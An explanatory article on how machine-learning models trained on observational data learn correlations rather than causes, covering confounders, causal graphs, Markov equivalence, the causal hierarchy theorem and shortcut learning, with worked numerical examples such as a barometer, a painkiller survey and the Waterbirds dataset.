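# False causes learned from correlations, and the harmful policies that follow

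## Prediction, causation and intervention

Most machine-learning systems learn from observational data, which are records of what happened without anyone setting the variables by experiment. Examples include hospital files, court records, payroll logs and most of the text on the web. A system learns from these records which things tend to occur together, which is often enough to predict one from another but not always enough to decide what to do. Two things may occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and people who act on the wrong explanation can waste their effort or do harm.

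Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists share a vocabulary for this difference, and a barometer is enough to explain most of it.

### Observing a value and setting it

When the air pressure over a region drops, the needle of a barometer falls, and rain often follows. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes a version of the example, with a storm instead of rain, from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.) Someone who recorded the needle's position and the weather would find a strong correlation, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make it rain.

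Two probabilities express the contrast. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which an observer finds X. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X from outside, which is called an intervention. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) quotes him as saying that P(Y|X) describes the individuals whose X happens to have a certain value, while P(Y|do(X)) describes the whole population if everyone had X fixed at that value.

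An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a diary covers 1,000 days and rain depends only on air pressure, falling on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days. The barometer usually indicates the pressure correctly, but not always.

| | Days | Days with rain | Days with a low needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 300 | 240 | 280 |
| Normal or high pressure | 700 | 70 | 20 |
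| All days | 1,000 | 310 | 300 |

Of the 300 days with a low needle, 226 are rainy (80 percent of 280, plus 10 percent of 20). So P(rain | needle low) is about 75 percent. Now suppose that someone glues the needle at "low" for all 1,000 days. It still rains on 310 of them, and P(rain | do(needle low)) is 31 percent, the ordinary rate of rain. (The 2021 summary puts this probability at zero, which is a slip: the glue does not prevent rain either.)

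Both figures are averages of the same two rates, 80 and 10 percent, and only the weights differ:

P(rain | needle low) = Σ P(rain | pressure) × P(pressure | needle low)

P(rain | do(needle low)) = Σ P(rain | pressure) × P(pressure)

The first sum gives low pressure a weight of 280/300 because a needle that moves freely is evidence about the pressure. When the needle is glued, its position is no evidence about the pressure, so low pressure keeps its ordinary weight of 300/1,000. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the two distributions can in principle differ by an arbitrarily large amount. They can also be identical. If people turn the knob on a gas grill for reasons unconnected with anything else that affects the flame, then watching the knob and turning it oneself give the same forecast of the flame.

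### Causal graphs and confounders

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow stands for a direct effect of one variable on another. The practice goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. For the barometer the graph is

needle ← air pressure → rain

with no arrow between needle and rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the arrows a precise meaning in terms of interventions: X has an arrow to Y if there is some way of fixing all the other variables such that changing X from outside still makes a difference to Y.

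An intervention on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The encyclopedia gives the example of a grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. A randomised trial works the same way, because when a coin flip decides who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

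Someone has to choose the arrows in a causal graph, and data alone often cannot determine them, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that causal conclusions always rest on substantive judgments about the problem that nobody can verify from the data alone.

In the barometer graph, air pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The correlation between needle and rain is real but spurious, meaning that it does not come from the feature causing the outcome. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose a doctor prescribes an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to fairly healthy patients, and both treatments work equally well. In the hospital's records, the expensive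 treatment will be associated with poor recoveries, but only because the patients who received it were more ill to begin with. Withdrawing that treatment would not improve recoveries.

The word "confounder" has a looser traditional use, for any variable associated with both the exposure (here the treatment) and the outcome. This use is inadequate because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias instead of removing it. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, found no agreed formal definition in the literature and compared six candidates. They settled on defining a confounder as a pre-exposure variable that belongs to some minimal set of variables whose adjustment removes the confounding. A variable can qualify without being a common cause, for instance by lying on the path between a common cause and the exposure. The common-cause definition is adequate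 for most practical purposes.

### What supervised training aims at

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model. Developers supply pairs of inputs X and known outcomes Y, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model until its errors on those pairs are small. The developers then test the model on new pairs from the same source.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the idea with abalone, a kind of sea snail, where the task is to predict an animal's sex from the number of rings on its shell. For each number of rings, the rule is to predict whichever sex is more common in the population. On the book's data, this means predicting "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine upwards. This rule makes fewer mistakes than any other that uses rings alone, even though growing a ninth ring does not turn a snail female.

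The same holds when the model outputs a number. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between outcome and prediction. For cases with a given input x, the average squared error of a prediction f splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − f)²

No choice of f can reduce the variance. The second part disappears when f equals E[Y | x], the average outcome among cases with that input. If Y is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, this average is P(Y=1 | x). So the ideal result of training, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, is P(Y | X), and the calculation does not involve the do-operator.

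Predictive models are also not trained to get the weight on each individual input right. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a regression estimates one coefficient at 1, give or take 0.001, and another at 4, give or take 10. Shrinking the second coefficient, possibly to zero, may improve predictions, because the noise in it can add more error than its information removes. Machine-learning methods do this deliberately but, according to the paper, methods tuned for good predictions give few useful guarantees about the coefficients. Inferring causes from a predictive model's weights is therefore risky both because the weights may be inaccurate and because even accurate weights may reflect only correlation.

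A model trained only on the needle's position will learn to forecast a 75 percent chance of rain when the needle is low, and the forecast will be right. If the developers add air pressure to the inputs, the needle becomes redundant, because on days with the same pressure the chance of rain is the same wherever the needle points. But the confounder is often missing from the records, and then the correlate is the best information available. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", because ignoring them would be wasteful unless someone has given the model a reason to.

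All this depends on the future resembling the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A barometer carried up a mountain reads lower in all weathers, so the learned rule will forecast rain on fine days. An intervention also produces a distribution shift. Once someone fixes the needle at "low", the model still forecasts a 75 percent chance of rain, while the actual rate is 31 percent.

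A shift can also occur when institutions change what they do. A risk score is a predicted probability of an outcome under the practices in force when the data were collected, and those practices seldom appear in the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart disease model, which strictly predicts heart disease in a place where doctors follow certain protocols for tests and medication. In criminal justice, bail reforms or new services for defendants may lower the rate of rearrest, and a model fitted to older records will then overestimate the risk.

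### When prediction is enough

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the available information about a case. "Take an umbrella if the barometer is low" and "detain the defendant if the score exceeds 0.7" are both policies. Whether a policy needs causal knowledge depends on how the action is supposed to do good.

Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two situations with an umbrella and a rain dance. Let a be the action, Y the amount of rain and u the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff is

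du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast of rain. The second term is any benefit that comes from changing the rain. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and its owner needs only a good forecast. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain. A barometer is an excellent guide to whether to carry an umbrella, but forcing its needle up won't keep the afternoon dry, because the needle doesn't affect the weather.

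Some real decisions resemble the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. A surgeon can use a forecast of death without knowing what causes it. They fitted a model to the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4 percent of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1 percent the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5 percent died in that period according to the paper's table, and 56 percent according to its text.

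Even here a causal question remains, because the patients most likely to die might also gain most from the operation. The researchers could check this only indirectly. They found that signs of need, such as visits to a physician for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This is reassuring, but it does not measure how much patients benefit from the operation.

The same model can thus be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) follows the philosopher Wendy Parker in judging models by their adequacy for a purpose, so a model that reproduces behaviour well may still be inadequate for intervening in it. It adds that an intervention in a model has to correspond to something a real person could carry out with the resources and information available to them.

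### Three senses of "learning a false cause"

If an ideally trained model contains no causal claims, it is not obvious how a system could learn a false cause. People use "learning a false cause" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Language models can state false causal claims in words. Pearl, in Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, traces their causal statements to training texts whose writers already had causal models of the world, so a program can extract the claims without processing the underlying data. Those writers are sometimes wrong. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) describes a University of Winnipeg study that found a correlation between heavy texting and "shallowness" in teenagers, which media outlets took as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow. A language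 model that repeats the media's claim has learned a false cause.

A system may also rely on a feature that is not a cause without stating anything. Kaddour and colleagues describe earlier image classifiers that had learned to recognise birds partly by the trees and branches around them, and that were more likely to misclassify the same object against a different background. Background scenery is a typical shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. Most documented failures of image classifiers, including medical ones, come from relying on non-causal features. Agents that learn from demonstrations or preferences can make the same mistake, called causal confusion, when they learn a correlate of the right action or reward instead of its cause. Because an agent acts on what it has learned, the mistake shows up directly in its behaviour.

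Finally, people may use a model's predictions to choose actions as if its inputs were causes, or as if a high score showed that a particular action would help. The model can be entirely accurate, and the error is in the policy. This sense applies to the pneumonia model in which asthma appears to protect patients, the use of poverty to predict crime, and employers who reward activity because it correlates with productivity. Hospital programmes that select patients by predicted cost have a similar problem, because cost is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the patient's need for care.

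Pretrial risk assessment in the United States shows that a prediction can be little help in choosing an action. Liu and colleagues describe tools that estimate the probability that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges use these estimates to decide on detention, but courts also use them to assign supervised release, which means electronic monitoring in Cook County and meant counselling and social services in a pilot programme in Queens. A defendant's score is the same whichever of these follows. Choosing well among them would require the treatment effect of each, meaning the difference it makes to whether this defendant comes to court, and the predicted probability, P(Y|X), does not include that effect.

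## How the same data can support different causes

More records of the same kind will not reveal the missing treatment effects, because causal graphs that fit the same records can imply different effects for the same action.

### One table, three graphs

In this invented example, a survey asks 1,000 people whether they take painkillers on most days (X = 1 if they do) and whether they often have headaches (Y = 1 if they do).

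| | People | With frequent headaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers on most days (X = 1) | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| No regular painkillers (X = 0) | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Would there be fewer headaches if everybody stopped taking painkillers? At least three graphs produce exactly these numbers.

| Graph | How it produces the survey's numbers | Headache rate if everyone stops |
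|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Half of all people take painkillers, which raise the chance of headaches from 10% to 30% | 10% |
| Y → X | 20% of people have headaches. 75% of them take painkillers, and so do 43.75% of everyone else | 20% |
| X ← Z → Y | Half of all people have an old neck injury (Z), which the survey did not ask about. 75% of the injured take painkillers, against 25% of the others. 40% of the injured have headaches, and nobody else does | 20% |

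Stopping painkillers would spare 100 people from headaches if the painkillers are the cause. If headaches lead people to take painkillers, or an injury leads to both, stopping the painkillers would prevent no headaches, and many people would lose their pain relief.

A better predictor cannot settle the matter. Under every one of these graphs, a randomly chosen person has a 0.15 chance of reporting both painkillers and headaches, 0.35 of painkillers only, 0.05 of headaches only and 0.45 of neither. If a, b, c and d people fall into these groups, the probability of the whole dataset is

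0.15^a × 0.35^b × 0.05^c × 0.45^d

whichever graph is true. Any method that scores the graphs by how well they fit the answers will score them equally. A survey of a billion people would measure the 30 and 10 percent more precisely, but someone who began by thinking the injury twice as likely an explanation as the painkillers would end with the same odds.

### Where misleading correlations come from

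The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the possible explanations of a correlation in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His common cause principle holds that if two events A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the formal version. A positive correlation means that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). If neither event causes the other, there is a common cause C for which

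p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) × p(B | not C)

p(A | C) > p(A | not C) and p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The two equations mean that once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A gives them no further information about B. In Reichenbach's term, C "screens off" A from B.

His own example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted on 10 percent of nights. Each actor falls ill on 80 percent of those nights and on 10 percent of the others. Each is therefore ill on 17 percent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent if the illnesses were independent. The leading lady is ill on 43 percent of the nights when her colleague is ill and 12 percent of the nights when he is well, because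 the food confounds the relationship between their illnesses. A manager might conclude that a good doctor for him would protect her too, but she will still be ill on 17 percent of nights unless the doctor does something about the food.

Reverse causation can be hard to spot because the order of events in the records can mislead. Some smokers quit because they have started to feel ill. If the diagnosis comes months later, the records will show quitting first and disease second, and a model trained on them may predict a higher risk for recent quitters than for people who still smoke. That prediction may be right, but using it to advise people to keep smoking would harm them.

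The common cause principle has limits. If a dart lands at random on a board with two overlapping regions, hitting one region correlates with hitting the other, although neither hit causes the other and no earlier event screens them off. Entangled particles in quantum mechanics also appear to violate the principle. The encyclopedia treats most everyday counterexamples as questions about the principle's scope. A more common problem for people who work with data is that a correlation may exist only among the cases somebody selected.

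Suppose 20 percent of 1,000 job applicants code well and 20 percent interview well, with no connection between the two skills. Then 40 applicants have both skills, 160 can only code, 160 can only interview and 640 can do neither. A company hires the 360 who have at least one skill. Among its staff, only 40 of the 200 good interviewees (20 percent) code well, while all 160 of the others do. A model trained on staff records will therefore treat interviewing well as a strong sign of poor coding. But the company would gain nothing by favouring applicants who interview badly, because 20 percent of applicants code well whether or not they interview well. Coaching programmers for interviews would not make them code worse either. Both skills affect who gets hired, and the correlation appears because the records include only people who were hired.

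Past decisions can also alter the outcomes that a model learns from. Suppose that 40 percent of vibrating machines in a factory would break down within a year without servicing, compared with 10 percent of other machines. The mechanics service every vibrating machine, which cuts its risk to 5 percent. If the records leave out the servicing, a model trained on them will associate vibration with a lower risk of breakdown, 5 percent instead of 10. Vibration does protect a machine in a sense, because it prompts the mechanics to service it. But a manager who uses the model to decide which machines can go without servicing will choose the vibrating ones, and their breakdown rate will rise to 40 percent. The same problem affects the pneumonia model in which asthma appears to protect patients.

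Confounding and past decisions often occur together. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. A quarter of all patients are naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure and no one else does, and the doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

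If everyone took the drug, only 25 percent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 percent would. Under the doctors' own practice, about 44 percent survive, which is better than either. A system that mistook the gap between 74 and 32 percent for the drug's effect and recommended the drug to everyone would replace a fairly good policy with the worst of the three.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

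Records of three or more variables carry more information about causes, because each causal graph implies that certain variables are independent. The barometer graph, needle ← air pressure → rain, implies that the needle's position and rain are independent among days with the same pressure. Someone who finds that they are still correlated on those days can reject the graph.

However, several graphs can imply the same pattern of independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence on observational data can distinguish them. The graph needle → air pressure → rain is Markov equivalent to the true one. If it were correct, forcing the needle down would lower the pressure, and it would then rain on about 75 percent of days instead of 31 percent. A perfect diary of needle, pressure and rain would be consistent with this graph, and people reject it only because they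 know how barometers work.

A collider is a variable on a path through the graph where two arrows meet head to head, such as b in a → b ← c. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) defines a path as active, given a set S of variables whose values are known, if S contains none of the path's non-colliders and every collider on the path is in S or has a descendant in S. Two variables are d-connected given S if an active path joins them. Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if, for every pair of variables and every set S that excludes them, the pair is d-connected given S in both graphs or in neither.

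The rule about colliders explains the hiring example. In the graph coding → hired ← interviewing, the path between the two skills is inactive among all applicants but becomes active when the analyst looks only at those who were hired.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found a graphical test that is quicker than checking every pair and every set. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states the resulting theorem, which it also credits to Frydenberg. Two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the set of pairs joined by an arrow in either direction. A v-structure is a collider a → b ← c in which no arrow joins a and c.

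The theorem shows where independences do reveal the direction of causes. Kaddour and colleagues describe a graph in which the season affects both how long a lawn sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and the sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement slippery. They state that flipping the arrows, so that slipperiness causes rain, leaves the independences unchanged. The theorem implies this is a mistake, because the flip removes the v-structure at the pavement. The sprinkler and the rain are independent among days in the same season in the original graph, but not in the flipped one. Good enough records could therefore count against the idea that slippery pavements cause rain.

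*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) found about 27 percent as many equivalence classes as graphs, which leaves fewer than four graphs per class on average. About 7 percent of graphs had no equivalents. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the average size of a randomly chosen graph's class stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are.

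The problem is harder than these averages suggest, because most possible graphs have arrows between a large share of their variables. Jahn and colleagues expect useful real-world graphs to be sparse, and they prove that the equivalence classes of sparse graphs can be exponentially large. An arrow from v to w is reversible when v and w have the same parents apart from v itself. If a graph has 20 reversible arrows with no variables in common, flipping them in every combination gives more than a million equivalent graphs.

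### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't depend on comparing graphs. They start from a structural causal model. This consists of background variables with a probability distribution, observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its causes. Such a model answers questions at three layers:

1. What does seeing X indicate about Y? This is P(Y | X).
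2. What would happen to Y if someone set X? This is P(Y | do(X)).
3. What would have happened in a case where X and Y have already taken their values, if X had been different? An example is whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

In words, the causal hierarchy theorem is that the facts at one layer almost never determine all the facts at the layer above.

Formally, M ~ᵢ M′ means that the models M and M′ agree on every statement at layer i. Layer j collapses to a lower layer i, relative to the true model M\*, if every model M with M\* ~ᵢ M also satisfies M\* ~ⱼ M. The theorem is that the models for which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure (the standard generalisation of length and volume) zero, under a suitable encoding of models as points in a space. So the probability of a collapse is zero for a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution.

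Observational probabilities alone never determine the effects of interventions, because every model has a rival with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues sketch the proof in two cases. In one, some observed variables depend on each other, and a single hidden variable can generate all of them in the right proportions. In this rival model, as in the neck injury graph, setting one observed variable doesn't change the others.

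In the other case, where the observed variables do not influence each other at all, an alternative explanation needs an influence that leaves no trace in the records. Suppose two unrecorded tosses of a fair coin determine each patient's treatment and recovery. Patients receive the treatment only if the tosses match, and they recover if the first toss is heads. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. The treatment would also cure anyone who tossed tails and then heads, but those patients never receive it because their tosses do not match. The records therefore show no correlation between treatment and recovery, yet treating everyone would raise recoveries from 50 to 75 percent. A system that learns only from correlations can miss real causes as well as learn false ones.

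### What assumptions can add

Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. The theorem applies to someone who has observational data and no assumptions about how the data arose. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes several assumptions that narrow the possibilities, some of them greatly.

One assumption is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none from two effects canceling out. Without it, an analyst can't use the theorem about v-structures to work back from data to graphs. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that for any given graph, exact cancellations have measure zero, so they would almost never occur if the strengths of the effects were random. But people adjust some of these strengths on purpose. If the mechanics service vibrating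 machines just enough to bring them down to the 10 percent breakdown rate of the others, vibration and breakdowns become independent in the records. Maintenance, medicine and thermostats are all meant to offset effects in a similar way.

Assumptions about noise can determine the direction of an arrow even when there are only two variables. Suppose Y is X plus some independent noise, and both X and the noise are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Y varies by the same amount whatever the value of X, but how much X varies depends on Y. When Y is close to 0, X must also be close to 0, and when Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1, but when Y is 1, X could be anywhere between 0 and 1. This asymmetry identifies X as the cause. It disappears if X and the noise both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Ibeling and Icard report that with linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden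 common causes, observational data are enough to recover the whole model. This method doesn't work for the painkiller survey, because its answers are only yes or no.

If a causal model may include hidden confounders, observational data alone can never determine it, according to Ibeling and Icard. Jahn and colleagues find that when hidden confounders are allowed, the average equivalence class grows at least exponentially with the square of the number of variables. Models in the same class can also differ in which variables an arrow joins, so the independences may not show whether a direct effect exists. Hidden confounders are common in practice. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which can affect both a patient's treatment and its outcome without appearing in the data.

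If any hidden cause is possible, the painkiller survey puts only loose limits on what a ban would do. Of the 500 people who don't take painkillers, 50 have headaches, and a ban would change nothing for them. Nobody has observed the other 500 without painkillers, so anywhere from none to all of them might have headaches after a ban. The overall headache rate, now 20 percent, could end up anywhere from 5 to 55 percent, so the survey rules out some extreme predictions but not a large increase in headaches.

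Analysts normally measure likely confounders and adjust for them, and randomised experiments can check how well this works. The online essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard, who compared standard regression estimates of the effects of American job programmes with the results of a randomised trial. By the essay's rough count, none of the 12 estimates for one programme and 4 of the 12 for another came reasonably close to the experimental result. Many of the inaccurate estimates were statistically significant. This is one old study of two programmes, and the essay notes that such comparisons are rare.

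## Shortcut features and why training favours them

Data that fit several causal graphs usually fit several prediction rules too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched the category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

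At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures did not show which rule the researchers intended.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how widely they work. This separates shortcut features from noise and from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training examples.

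| Type of feature | Example | Training data | New data from the same source | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | A white pixel anywhere in the picture | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Random specks in particular training pictures | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Shape | Works | Works | Works |

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines spurious correlations and shortcuts. A task maps input features to target features, and F_relevant is the subset of input features that should determine the targets. Any correlation between a target and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

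By this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the task as well as on what causes what. A lake in the background is a shortcut if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but if the task is to sort photographs by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird is the shortcut. The strength of the correlation makes no difference, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

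Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of these correlations. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than other birds do. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people collected the data, for instance if the photographer of the waterbirds signed the pictures and the other photographers did not. Collecting pictures more carefully would remove the signature problem, but a perfectly representative sample would still show most waterbirds near water.

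Shortcuts only partly overlap with social bias. A model that judges hair colour partly by gender is using a shortcut, and it may also treat people unfairly. But a feature such as race could predict an outcome reliably under all conditions and still be one that a lender should not use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model can also perform worse for one group, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if that group's examples are more complex for the model to learn.

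### When the shortcut carries more information

The simplest reason for a model to use a shortcut is that the shortcut is the better predictor. Suppose that half of a collection of bird photographs show waterbirds and half show landbirds. The background matches the label in 95 percent of them. The visible shape of the bird matches in only 90 percent, because some birds are far away or partly hidden. For a given label, the two are independent. In 1,000 photographs, this gives:

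| | Shape matches | Shape misleads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Background misleads | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The weight of each clue is its log-odds, and the log-odds of independent clues add up:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

When shape and background agree, their log-odds add up to 5.14, a probability of 99.4 percent. When they conflict, the log-odds favour the background's answer by 0.75, a probability of 68 percent. The best possible predictor therefore follows the background in every conflict, and shape affects only its confidence.

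This predictor classifies 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, while a rule that used only shape would classify 900 correctly. On the 50 birds photographed against the wrong background, the predictor's accuracy is 0 percent and the shape rule's is 90 percent. In a place where only half the backgrounds matched, the predictor's accuracy would fall to 50 percent and the shape rule's would stay at 90 percent. Training on more photographs from the original collection would not help, because the predictor is already the best one for that collection.

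*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for models trained to minimise average error, there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so relying on the feature can improve performance on data from the same source.

An experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) has the same structure. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit itself predicted the label only 75 percent of the time. The digit's colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 percent in another, but only 10 percent of the time in the test data. A network with standard training scored 91.1 percent on the training data and 23.7 percent on the test data. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0 percent on the test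 data. *Gradient Starvation* presents this as evidence about how networks learn, but any method that aims for the best prediction on the training data would have favoured colour.

### When the intended feature is fully reliable

Networks often use the background even when shape always matches the label. The background adds nothing in that case, so the best possible predictor would ignore it.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, with 95 percent of waterbirds and landbirds alike on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The bird's species determines the label in every image.

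The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet50, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 percent, but it scored only 60.0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that relied only on the background would have scored zero on that combination, so this one must have used the birds to some extent.

When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8 percent, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7 percent. One would expect this if the network learned backgrounds first, although networks may also learn rare groups slowly for other reasons.

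Label errors make the worst-group results look somewhat worse than they are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. A network that correctly classifies one of them as a landbird is marked wrong.

The same 2019 paper found a larger gap on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Test accuracy was 94.8 percent on average but 41.1 percent for the worst group. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such gaps and tested some of them on the same two datasets.

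### Simplicity bias

One explanation is that training settles on simple rules, after which nothing pushes it towards complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if a gap separates the positive examples from the negative ones, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

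Researchers trained networks on artificial datasets in which one simple feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly. When they then shuffled the simple feature among the examples, which broke its link with the label, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. Shuffling all the banded features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature did learn the banded features, and reached 100 percent accuracy with them.

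The researchers then weakened the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95 percent of labels. Each of the other features, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature alone and scored about 95 percent on new data. The bias thus reduced accuracy even when conditions were the same as in training.

A test with images gave a similar result. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

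Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a stylised version of the task, a network with one hidden layer learns almost only the simple feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) added a general definition of a feature, which earlier work had lacked, and established the bias for networks of that type. As Shah and colleagues say, it is a hypothesis that shortcuts in real data are simple in this sense, and a forest behind a bird, for example, is not obviously simpler than the bird.

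### Gradient starvation

Another explanation is that learning one feature first can slow a network's learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

Classifiers usually train on a measure of error called cross-entropy. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, the margin m of an example is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, so a large positive margin means that the model is confidently right. The example's loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its pull on the model's weights is proportional to the slope of that loss:

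1 / (1 + e^m)

The slope of the logistic loss is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Suppose a network learns backgrounds quickly and soon reaches a margin of 5 on the 95 percent of photographs where the background matches the bird. Those photographs then have almost no influence on training, even though they contain most of the information about shape. The other 5 percent still influence it strongly, but the network may fit them by memorising the images.

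Pezeshki and colleagues gave a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the trained model's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They proved that this happens with two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

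In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two sets of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the sets, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone was barely enough to separate the sets, and the network used only that coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

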